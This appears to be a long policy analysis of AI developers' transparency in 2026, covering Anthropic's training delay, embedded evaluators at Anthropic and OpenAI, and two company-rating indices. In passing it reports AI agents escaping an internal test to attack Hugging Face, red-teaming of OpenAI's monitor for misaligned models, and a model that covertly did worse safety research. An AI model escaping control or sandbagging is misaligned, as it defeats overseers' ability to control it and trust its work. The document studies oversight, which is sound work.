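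The staff transfers seem better evidence than the delay. Moving more than 100 technical people, including senior leads, takes them away from work that makes money, and a company would struggle to mislead its own employees about whether it had happened. The 18,000 fixed security issues are harder to interpret without knowing how serious they were. Outside evaluators embedded in the company could check the schedule, the transfers and the security work better than the public could.

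In October, before Anthropic announced the delay, Calvin and Amodei argued about the company's willingness to make sacrifices. Calvin's complaints included the weaker policy, $500 billion in deals for computing power, heavy use of that power to speed up AI research, and an in-house chip design team. He also pointed out that Claude now "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI development tasks. The size of the computing deals seems especially relevant to the 2023 promise to keep the company's finances ready for a pause. That promise does not appear among the governance commitments in version 3.0.

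Amodei replied that the spending and the use of Claude were ordinary business and predated his call for pacing. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled some other matters better, including a letter to Congress about Claude's break-ins and a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state law. He also listed sacrifices the company had made for safety, such as supporting California's SB 53, blocking many biology requests, delaying the general release of Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. In his view, these "far outweigh" Calvin's list.

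The examples on Amodei's October list are good evidence that Anthropic will lose some customers or revenue to prevent misuse. Calvin was more concerned with whether the company would slow development of more capable models, and a company can turn away customers while speeding up its research. The pretraining delay addresses his concern better than any of Amodei's examples because it directly holds back a more capable model.

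Mowshowitz accepts that several of Anthropic's decisions were very costly, but he believes that in some cases the company had no choice, for legitimate reasons the public could not easily see. This makes a costly act harder to read as a sign of good intentions, because a company that delays out of necessity looks the same from outside as one that delays voluntarily.

Mowshowitz's larger objection is to Anthropic's strategy itself. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls it a "race to the top", in which Anthropic adopts good safety practices and competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. He says this works better for the leading company, but concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is therefore encouraging others to race toward superintelligence as well as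 better safety, and that the safety standard at the "top" is still far too low. He also notes that Amodei admits the strategy works to some extent from second place. If so, Anthropic could delay for longer than six weeks without giving up its influence on other companies.

Amodei still considers a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He believes Anthropic can build AI safely and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is also a promise to pause, but it depends on what the company's leaders believe. Anthropic's 2023 promise depended on test results and a list of required protections, which gave outsiders some basis for arguing that it was time to stop.

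In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. He therefore wants AI research paused as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about negotiating an international slowdown. If those negotiations failed, he would want development to resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. Lifland and Amodei agree that China matters but disagree about how close researchers are to making superintelligence safe. Short delays could make a real difference if that work will take only a year or two, but if it will take ten years, a six-week delay is a little over 1 percent of the time needed.

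Others object to letting Anthropic set the pace of development at all. In September, Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was calling for a slowdown while it was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares. Amodei's proposed legislation would take part of the decision away from companies. Ortutay reports that he wants the law to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Anthropic made a similar promise about its own models in 2023, but the law would also apply to its competitors.

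Without such a law, Anthropic will decide in January whether it has met its own standard. It could publish that standard before training starts, along with the results of its security and alignment tests and the names of those who approved the run. Readers could then compare the decision with the reasons Amodei gave for the delay.

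## Outside evaluators working inside the companies

In September 2026, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman each promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with nearly the same access as employees. These evaluators could read what a company won't publish and tell the public whether the evidence supports its conclusions. Anthropic announced its first such arrangement on October 15, and OpenAI followed on November 16.

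Until then, outsiders had mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It added that safety also depends on a company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can examine by testing the model alone. Apollo hoped to become an embedded evaluator itself, but the July attack supports its argument, since the agents escaped during an internal test.

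### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Six METR staff now work at Anthropic with company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but can't publish everything behind them because some details would help malicious actors or competitors. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

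In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI describes narrower agreements it signed with METR, Apollo, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. The four organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| Arrangement | Access | Questions | Publication |
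|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like, for six staff | Risk assessments, with METR in control of its conclusions | No veto; narrow redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run | Redactions and delays possible |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems, for six staff over four months | Four agreed claims about whether models subvert their developer's control | Two reports; OpenAI may not cut a finding just because it is unfavourable |
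| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected tests, for six weeks from early December | How well OpenAI's alignment tests work | No results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internals of models | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce wrote that its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. OpenAI approves each Transluce staff member embedded there and decides on each request for more access, though Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refuses. Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish the results, which is a serious gap because the public has few other ways to learn about such models. The full findings will go to the OpenAI foundation's Safety and Security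 Committee, which can stop a release.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seem free to talk to OpenAI's employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None can read staff messages on Slack. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but says the agreements don't meet Altman's promise.

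Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose Alder, the hypothetical developer that delayed its model by six weeks, had the same agreement with an evaluator. If an employee mentioned that the head of safety had asked for six months, the evaluator could publish this only if Alder confirmed it or the evaluator found other evidence, which would be hard without access to internal messages. If Alder declined to confirm it, the evaluator could report that and explain how it limited its conclusions. If Alder had not approved the employee in advance, the evaluator would have to involve Alder before any substantive conversation.

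The agreed questions at OpenAI cover models and the tools for testing and monitoring them. An evaluator could answer all of them without learning who approved a training run or whether anyone objected. Amodei's September proposal was broader. He wanted evaluators to verify that a company keeps its safety commitments and to report incidents. At Anthropic, that could include checking whether the company meets its own standard before it resumes pretraining in January.

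### Money and independence

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides temporary workspace. Anthropic does not count evaluators who own equity in the company as independent. METR also has substantial funding of its own, and reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work for OpenAI. He also cites a report that Goodfire turned down an acquisition offer from OpenAI worth more than $5 billion, which suggests that it values its independence.

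Personal ties may be harder to avoid than financial ones. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that the shared research centre it works from hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026) points out in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest. Few people outside the companies know enough to evaluate them, so applying that standard might exclude many of the best candidates. Evaluation groups could still disclose each staff member's ties and keep the people with the closest ties off a given assessment.

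### METR's first findings at Anthropic

On November 5, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR began the work on August 12, two months before Anthropic announced the embedded team. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and time with researchers. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

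Anthropic's capability threshold for automated research is two years of AI progress in one, which means doubling the pace. In its public August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from one of the private indicators that research was moving 1.97 times as fast as before. At that pace, two years of progress would take about 12.2 months. The public statement may have been accurate, but it gave readers little idea of how close the company was to its threshold.

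METR also published a *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Only a reader of the private report could have noticed how much doubt the public version left out. Embedded evaluators are supposed to provide this kind of check on private reasoning.

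For October, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Two years of progress might therefore take anywhere from 8 to 18 months, and nobody could say with confidence which side of the threshold the company was on. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Brinsa points out that a researcher who sets up experiments faster may still have to wait for a training run.

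Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". This right was broader than the narrow redactions Anthropic had described in October. METR could say where a redaction affected its conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them by saying the information was commercially valuable and might help rivals speed up. METR said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

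METR had publicly criticized Anthropic's arguments before. In a May review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) wrote that, based on the report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed that the risk from automated research was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests. But in both reviews METR agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk, and outsiders have not yet seen what happens when the two disagree about that.

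The Apollo and Transluce pilots at OpenAI will run into 2027, but in October METR published the results of an earlier exercise there. One METR employee and one Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring misaligned models and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March, with similar results. These exercises gave both companies specific weaknesses to fix, and the findings depended less on judgement than an estimate of research speed does.

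Deep access also makes evaluators a target for thieves, since one evaluator may hold several developers' secrets. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive.

### Publishing the evidence as well as the verdict

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, thinks talk of "verifying" safety claims is premature. She argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that companies' claims about loss of control are too general and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control, and good results on alignment tests may only show that the model learned to do well on those tests. No company's public claims cover all the important questions,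 so an evaluator who confirmed every existing claim would still leave much of the danger unexamined.

Cotra wants outside investigators to produce new evidence, as scientists do, and to publish as much of it as they can. Readers would have to trust that the investigators were not lying, but could judge for themselves what the evidence meant. Cotra expects three benefits:

1. Companies could learn from one another's safety work. Sharing details privately with a competitor is difficult both socially and legally, so they mostly learn about each other from what is public, and current reports often lack the detail needed to copy a method.
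2. Scientists outside the companies could take part in setting safety standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but have much less to gain from moving fast.
3. Other experts could judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

If companies adopted this idea, METR would probably get more work and influence, though the change would also expose METR's own mistakes. Cotra concedes that investigators can't publish everything, and that METR withheld its prompts and code from the Hugging Face report.

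A harder problem with the first benefit is that rivals who read public reports closely enough to copy a safety method can also copy a method for faster research. Anthropic redacted evidence from the November assessment because it could help other developers accelerate their research. Evidence about monitoring or misbehaviour should be easier to publish, and METR published a lot of it after the Hugging Face attack.

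Miles Brundage, who once led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, and colleagues put more faith in verification. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), they proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" that describe how much confidence an audit can justify. Level 1 is an audit with limited time and access, much like the outside evaluations companies already commissioned. At Level 4, auditors would check a company continuously and thoroughly enough to detect active attempts to deceive them. Countries might need that much confidence to rely on a treaty.

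By this standard, Transluce's six-week pilot belongs near the bottom of the scale. METR's arrangement with Anthropic seems stronger because it is ongoing and gives broader access, but it is still far from level 4, since Anthropic could decline individual requests during the first assessment. The levels also address a weakness in Cotra's approach, which is that published evidence helps readers only if the company gave the investigators a fair sample. OpenAI's first sets of transcripts from the July attack, for example, left out most of the relevant activity. But an auditor could reach a high level and still publish only a verdict, which would leave outside scientists with little to examine.

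### Bank examiners and the law

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Examiners work on the premises of the largest American banks all year. They have legal authority to inspect a bank's records and question its officers under oath, and corruptly obstructing an examination is a crime. The examiners' agencies can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, fine it or remove its executives.

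METR has none of these powers. Gyges, writing before Anthropic announced its terms, objected that METR has "no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion". A bank can't dismiss its examiners after a bad report. If Anthropic ended its arrangement with METR, it would attract bad publicity and might lose the trust of some of its staff, but METR could not compel it to restore access. OpenAI's pilots with Apollo and Transluce will expire without OpenAI having to cancel them. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow theirs with a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

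Bank examiners can be independent even though national banks pay fees to their regulator. The fees are compulsory, so they give the banks little influence. Examiners tell the public much less than METR does, because their reports are confidential and banks generally may not publish them. Examiners' legal powers also help only if supervisors use them in time. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved findings from its supervisors, according to the Federal Reserve's own review.

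Anthropic, which signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in the autumn, describes it as a pledge by companies to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could keep that pledge without giving evaluators anything like an employee's access. OpenAI presented its November agreements as meeting its commitments under the Accord and did not mention Altman's more ambitious promise. Mowshowitz finds it plausible that the agreements do meet the Accord, but worries that OpenAI is retreating from that promise.

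In November Amodei proposed legislation, based on five principles, that would require developers to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and host embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits so that recursive self-improvement never becomes complete, and would pace development at the frontier. Such a law could stop a company from ending the evaluators' access at will. It would also have to settle who appoints the evaluators and who decides on redactions. If companies could still choose their own evaluators, Anthropic could respond to a harsh report by replacing METR with a friendlier organisation.

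## Two scorecards of company openness

Two groups publish scorecards of AI companies, based mostly on public documents. A Stanford-led team scores how much the companies disclose. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute has experts grade how well they handle safety. Both rank Anthropic above the other frontier developers but give it a mediocre mark.

### A hundred yes-or-no indicators

The Stanford-led team started its Foundation Model Transparency Index in October 2023. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which companies build other products. The December 2025 edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. A company gets one point for each indicator on which it discloses enough, and zero otherwise. Thirty-four indicators cover what goes into a model, such as training data and computing power.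 Thirty cover the model itself, including its abilities, risks and release, and 36 cover what happens once people use it.

The researchers asked 23 companies to report on their flagship models, and seven agreed. For six others, including Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek, the researchers wrote the reports with help from an AI agent that searched for public documents. Two team members scored each indicator separately, agreed 89 percent of the time, and settled the rest by discussion. Companies could then object or disclose more, which raised the average score by almost 10 points.

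IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. Writer and AI21 Labs, which also sell mainly to businesses, came next with 72 and 66. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta scored between 31 and 46, and xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. The index's report suggests that large developers want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little to gain from a high one.

IBM's score is weak evidence of how openly a company would discuss a dangerous model. IBM estimated that its model cost about $10 million to build, so it was far from the frontier. IBM earned the point for evaluating risks by publishing scores for seven harms, such as explicit content, discrimination and substance abuse. Business customers may find those scores useful, but they don't cover the catastrophic risks that frontier developers warn about.

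Anthropic used the same sentence to explain why it withheld information on 27 of the 100 indicators, saying the information was proprietary. Google gave more specific reasons. For example, it wrote that exact figures for computing power, combined with other details, could help competitors or attackers work out its methods. Yet both companies disclosed enough about how they protect model weights from theft to earn the point for that indicator, so some security information is evidently safe to publish.

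### The fall from 58 to 41

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) presented this as a loss of transparency, though it mentioned that the criteria had changed. Most of the drop came from a change in which companies were scored.

The average score of the nine companies that appear in both editions fell by only five or six points, from about 55 to 49. The four newcomers (DeepSeek, Alibaba, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5, while the five companies that left the index must have averaged more than 60 the year before. Among the nine, IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16, while Mistral lost 37, Meta lost 29 and OpenAI lost 14.

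The smaller drop is also hard to interpret, because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. Fifty-five were new, and the team made the rest by rewriting, splitting or merging older ones. Some became stricter. Under the old rules, a company could earn a point just by saying that its language model was capable of "text generation". Under the new ones, it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have. A company that published exactly the same information in both years could therefore have lost points.

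The share of contacted companies that submitted reports also fell, from 74 percent in 2024 to 30 percent in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024, but the researchers wrote them in 2025. This probably lowered the two companies' scores, since a company can disclose facts in its own report that outsiders can't find. In 2025, companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high on average as the others, though this may be partly because secretive companies are less willing to write one.

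The best evidence of declining openness is information that companies used to publish but no longer do. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but did not name a provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data, and Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 model. These examples support the claim that some companies became more secretive, but the industry as a whole changed much less than the 17-point fall suggests.

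### Seven experts and six domains

For its Summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute compared nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Its staff collected evidence up to June 3, 2026, and sent the companies a survey, which five answered.

Seven experts in AI research and governance then graded the companies from A+ to F, each in the domains they knew best. The institute set no fixed weights within a domain, so one reviewer could treat whistleblower protection as crucial while another largely ignored it. The institute averaged the grades within each domain, then averaged those results across domains. It keeps the individual grades confidential.

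For the domain on safety frameworks, the institute used indicators and evidence from SaferAI, a nonprofit that publishes its own ratings of these frameworks. The institute's panel did its own grading, but the two sets of ratings share much of the same evidence, so high marks in both are weaker confirmation than two separate investigations would give.

Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 on a scale where an A is 4), followed by OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01), both with a C. Meta got a D+, the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also gives OpenAI's grade as a C, although one passage in the institute's report gives it as a C+. The institute's other grades imply that a C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C when its score dropped from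 2.31 in the previous edition to 2.28.

In information sharing, Anthropic got a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B-, and Meta a D+. xAI, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D, and DeepSeek and Mistral a D-. Since the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), Anthropic had fallen from an A-, OpenAI from a B and xAI from a C, while Google DeepMind had risen from a C. Small changes may mean little, because the panel gained a member between the two editions and reviewers could change what they emphasised.

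Only two of the ten indicators in this domain concern technical documents. They cover whether a company publishes its model's system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a user types anything) and a description of how the model should behave. Only Anthropic published both. Five indicators cover whether a company signed or took part in initiatives such as the European Code of Practice or the Seoul commitments. The other three cover incident reporting, lobbying and leaders' openness about extreme risk.

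### Leaders' openness and companies' behaviour

On extreme risk, the institute looks at how often, specifically and prominently a company and its leaders discuss catastrophic outcomes, and whether they support their claims with evidence. It describes Anthropic's leaders as among the most consistent in raising the subject and says Sam Altman has become somewhat more optimistic. Demis Hassabis often discusses extreme risks, but the leaders of Google, which owns his company, do not. Elon Musk also warns about them, but xAI says nothing about them, and Mistral's leaders dismiss them.

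A company can do well on this indicator without explaining any of its own safety decisions. In its evidence on Anthropic, the institute says that the leaders' conviction and the company's commitments "have begun to move in opposite directions", because the leaders' warnings became sharper while the company weakened its promise to pause. The reviewers did not grade each indicator separately, so readers can't tell how much Anthropic gained from its leaders' warnings.

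One of the report's main findings is that "safety rhetoric outpaces revealed behavior" at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. Most of the evidence is about politics. Hassabis has said that the world must take AI risks as seriously as climate change, yet a trade association that includes Google opposed SB 315, an Illinois bill requiring independent audits. OpenAI endorsed the bill, but its co-founder Greg Brockman helped found Leading the Future, a political group that has raised more than $125 million and opposes "burdensome regulation", including compulsory safety tests before release. OpenAI says it does not directly fund any such group. Musk personally supported California's SB 1047, while xAI has taken no public position on most of the laws the institute examined.

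These examples are good evidence that some leaders' words are a poor guide to what their companies want from legislators. The case against Google is a little weaker than it looks, because a trade association doesn't always represent the views of every member. The finding is also worded too broadly, because the examples don't show whether the companies' safety decisions matched their leaders' words. To learn that, the reviewers would have needed to see how the companies made those decisions, and most of that information is private.

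### The companies that appear in both indices

Eight companies appear in both indices. The table ranks them from first to eighth in each, leaving out companies that appear in only one.

| Company | Transparency points, 2025 | Rank | Safety score, 2026 | Rank | Information sharing, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 1 | 2.66 | 1 | B+ |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 41 | 2 | 2.01 | 3 | B- |
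| OpenAI | 35 | 3 | 2.28 | 2 | B- |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 4 | 0.47 | 7 | D- |
| Meta | 31 | 5 | 1.32 | 4 | D+ |
| Alibaba | 26 | 6 | 0.87 | 5 | D |
| Mistral | 18 | 7 | 0.33 | 8 | D- |
| xAI | 14 | 8 | 0.65 | 6 | D |

DeepSeek's ranks differ the most. It is fairly open to engineers who want to study its model. It gives away the model's weights, and it earned 44 percent of the available points on computing power, twice as much as any other company in the table. But it has not published a safety framework and discloses very little about what danger would make it stop. It earned only 20 percent of the points on risks.

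Google and OpenAI swap places for a similar reason. Google disclosed more than OpenAI about its training data, which the institute does not grade. OpenAI earned 60 percent of the points on risks and 80 percent on safeguards built into the model, while Google earned 20 percent and 40 percent. If Wan and colleagues had scored only these two subjects, OpenAI would have finished ahead of Google, as it did in the institute's index.

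The two groups also examined different models, about a year apart. The Stanford-led team scored Meta on Llama 4 and xAI on Grok 3, their flagship models in May 2025. The institute considered Meta's later model, Muse Spark, for which Meta had published a safety report. By then, xAI had published a safety framework. Both companies rank higher in the institute's index, perhaps partly because of these newer documents.

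### Indicators on safety decisions

The next table lists the indicators that come closest to each part of a safety decision.

| Part of the decision | Transparency index | Safety index |
|---|---|---|
| What the company decided | Stages of the model's release | No direct indicator |
| Who decided | Body that reviews models before deployment; organisation chart | Company structure; risk governance |
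| Reasons | Risk thresholds | Risk analysis and evaluation, which includes thresholds |
| Evidence | Ten indicators on risks and safeguards | Six indicators on risk assessment |

Most of the relevant indicators concern evidence, and those on reasons cover only the general rules a company sets in advance. None of the 137 indicators in the two indices measures whether a company explains why it released, delayed or stopped a particular model, or discloses whether anyone objected. The transparency index used to cover how developers make release decisions, but its 2025 edition addresses this through release stages and risk thresholds. Seven of the 13 companies disclosed their stages, and seven disclosed thresholds.

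Alder, the hypothetical developer that delayed its model by six weeks, could publish a single web page that lists its usual steps before a release, defines unacceptable risk and names its safety board. That page could earn Alder the points for stages, thresholds and a review body, even if Alder did not disclose the failed trials or the head of safety's request for a six-month delay.

The institute's survey produced more information about actual decisions than the indicators did. OpenAI replied that outsiders had finished their safety tests of GPT-5.5 only after the model was in broad use inside the company. Google DeepMind said it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between the last safety tests and the release. It chose the answer that it had described all such changes in the model's documentation, but added that the model card had not mentioned them.

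The companies gave both replies voluntarily, and both concern choices that were hard to see from outside. A future survey could also ask who approved the latest release, what test result would have stopped it, and whether anyone with a formal role in the decision had wanted to delay it. The index could record any refusal to answer.

### Self-reported evidence and the institute's campaigns

Neither group audits the companies. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify the companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are true. It also says it can be hard to tell a secretive company from one that handles safety badly. A careful company could therefore get a low grade because it publishes nothing, while another could get a high grade for safety documents it doesn't fully follow.

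One of Anthropic's survey answers shows the problem. When asked whether it had a plan for keeping artificial general intelligence safe and controllable, the company chose "Yes, internally" and linked to its compliance framework. A few months later, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Both statements could be true, because superintelligence would be far more capable than the AI in the survey question. The reviewers saw only the first statement and had no access to any internal plan.

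The Future of Life Institute also campaigns on the subject it grades. Its *Wrapping up 2025* (2025) describes a creative contest it ran called "Keep the Future Human". The institute also organized the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. One of the ten information-sharing indicators records whether a company has endorsed this statement, and another records whether it answered the institute's survey. A company could be very open about its decisions and still disagree with the proposed ban.

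These two indicators probably have little effect on most of the results. If the reviewers weighted all ten indicators equally, these two would make up one thirtieth of the overall score, or at most 0.14 points, which is less than the gaps between the top three companies. Z.ai's chief executive was the only one of the nine companies' leaders to sign the statement, but Z.ai still got a D for information sharing. Even one indicator could matter near a grade boundary, though. xAI, which didn't answer the 2026 survey, failed by about 0.05 points, and full marks for answering could have added 0.07 under equal weights.

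Several reviewers have also taken public positions. David Krueger helped start the 2023 statement on extinction risk, which Stuart Russell signed. Sneha Revanur founded Encode, whose general counsel has criticised both OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest. Strong views on AI risk don't make their grades wrong, but a panel with different views might have given less weight to existential safety, where no company got better than a D+.

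The Stanford-led team has ties of its own. Kevin Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, though the team says it had finalised the scores by then. Rishi Bommasani, who leads the index, helped write the European Code of Practice. These ties are less worrying than they would be in the institute's index, because the team publishes a report on each company showing why the company did or didn't get each point, which readers can check.

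Both groups stopped collecting evidence too early to cover the attack on Hugging Face, the pauses in training or the arrival of embedded evaluators. The institute publishes its index twice a year and the Stanford-led team calls its own annual, so new editions of both are due around the end of 2026.

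## What the cases share and how to weigh a warning

The table compares the main cases. The delay runs from the event or decision to its first public disclosure, unless the entry says otherwise.

| Case | First disclosed by | Delay | Reasons the company gave | Could outsiders check the evidence? | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction warnings, from 2023 | Company leaders | Not applicable | Arguments, with few figures | No | Little for most speakers |
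| Test of GPT-4 in India, 2022 | A former OpenAI employee | Over a year | None for skipping the safety board | Partly, after Microsoft confirmed it | Bad publicity |
| Altman's dismissal, 2023 | OpenAI's board | None, but six months for the first examples | Lack of candour | Partly, from later testimony | Most staff threatened to leave |
| Late model cards for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, 2025 | Outsiders could see the gap at launch | 22 days and six weeks until the cards | Google called its release experimental; xAI gave none | Not until the cards appeared | Criticism, no fine |
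| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Fortune, after a leak | A month from first internal use | The model's hacking ability | Partly, from a redacted risk report | Nine weeks before a version for general sale |
| Attack on Hugging Face, 2026 | Hugging Face | Five or six days | Unknown software flaws and missed warnings | Largely, through METR | A pause and a lawsuit |
| Agents' posts on a German wiki, 2026 | Outside researchers | Weeks, by one report | None known | Yes, from the site's edit history | Bad publicity |
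| OpenAI's missing risk tiers, 2026 | The Midas Project | Tiers still missing in September | An older framework applied | No | None by early December |
| OpenAI's September pause, 2026 | OpenAI | Six weeks or more until it gave details | A model had reached the internet | No | 11 days of training |
| Speed of research at Anthropic, 2026 | METR | Up to three months | Trade secrets | Partly, with much of the best evidence redacted | None clear |
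| Anthropic's training delay, 2026 | Anthropic | Unknown | A higher standard of alignment and security | Not yet | At least six weeks, if it was ready to start |
| Cryptographic weaknesses, 2026 | US agencies | Unknown | Protecting systems in use | No, though a British official confirmed them | An early change of its own encryption |

Companies tended to be the first to disclose their own cautious decisions, such as a pause, while news of problems usually came from a former employee, a journalist, a watchdog or the victim. The clearest exception is OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra had covertly done worse work on safety research, a finding the company could probably have kept private.

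The disclosure delays look much shorter in 2026 than in 2022, but this is weak evidence that companies have become more open, because a 2026 decision that takes two years to become public can't be in the table yet. The table also leaves out every failure that nobody has disclosed, so we can't use it to estimate how often companies hide one.

Even a pause that a company announces can be hard to date. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported on July 30 that Sam Altman said the Hugging Face attack had forced OpenAI to pause its training. Nineteen days later, OpenAI announced its two-week pause of some reinforcement learning. Altman may have meant an earlier pause or the start of this one.

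The most expensive acts of caution are among the hardest to check. For example, the public has only Dario Amodei's account of Anthropic's training delay. No company in these cases volunteered whether anyone inside had objected to its decision.

### Belief, truth and sound decisions

People arguing about a warning often mix up whether the speaker believes it, whether it is true, and whether the speaker's company is making sound decisions. A chief executive's sincerity doesn't make a warning true, and the same warning can turn out to be right even when it comes from a marketing manager who privately thinks the danger is nonsense. Leaders who understand the danger can still launch a model too early.

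What speakers give up is some evidence of what they believe. Test results, incidents and the judgement of other experts help show whether a warning is true. To judge a company's decision, an outsider needs to know what the company knew at the time, what else it could have done and why it chose as it did.

Competitive pressure may explain why AI leaders who fear extinction keep building AI, though many people reason that they would stop if the fear were real. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes company leaders asking governments and rivals to impose the restraint they feel unable to adopt alone.

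Suppose, using invented figures, that two developers agree the chance of extinction is 10 percent if both race, 9 percent if only one slows down and 4 percent if both do. A developer that slows down alone lowers the risk by only one percentage point and loses its lead, so a sincere leader might well keep racing while calling for an agreement. Racing is therefore poor evidence that the leader is lying about the risk.

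It doesn't follow that racing is a sound decision. Lowering the chance that everyone dies by one percentage point would save about 80 million lives on average. A leader who believed these figures would need a very good reason not to slow down even if competitors didn't, such as strong evidence that staying ahead would remove more danger than stopping. That evidence would have to come from inside the company, and the public has seen little of it.

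### Why cheap warnings are vague

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard economic model of cheap talk. A sender who knows something that a receiver doesn't sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. Sending the message doesn't directly change either one's payoff, and nobody can check whether it is true.

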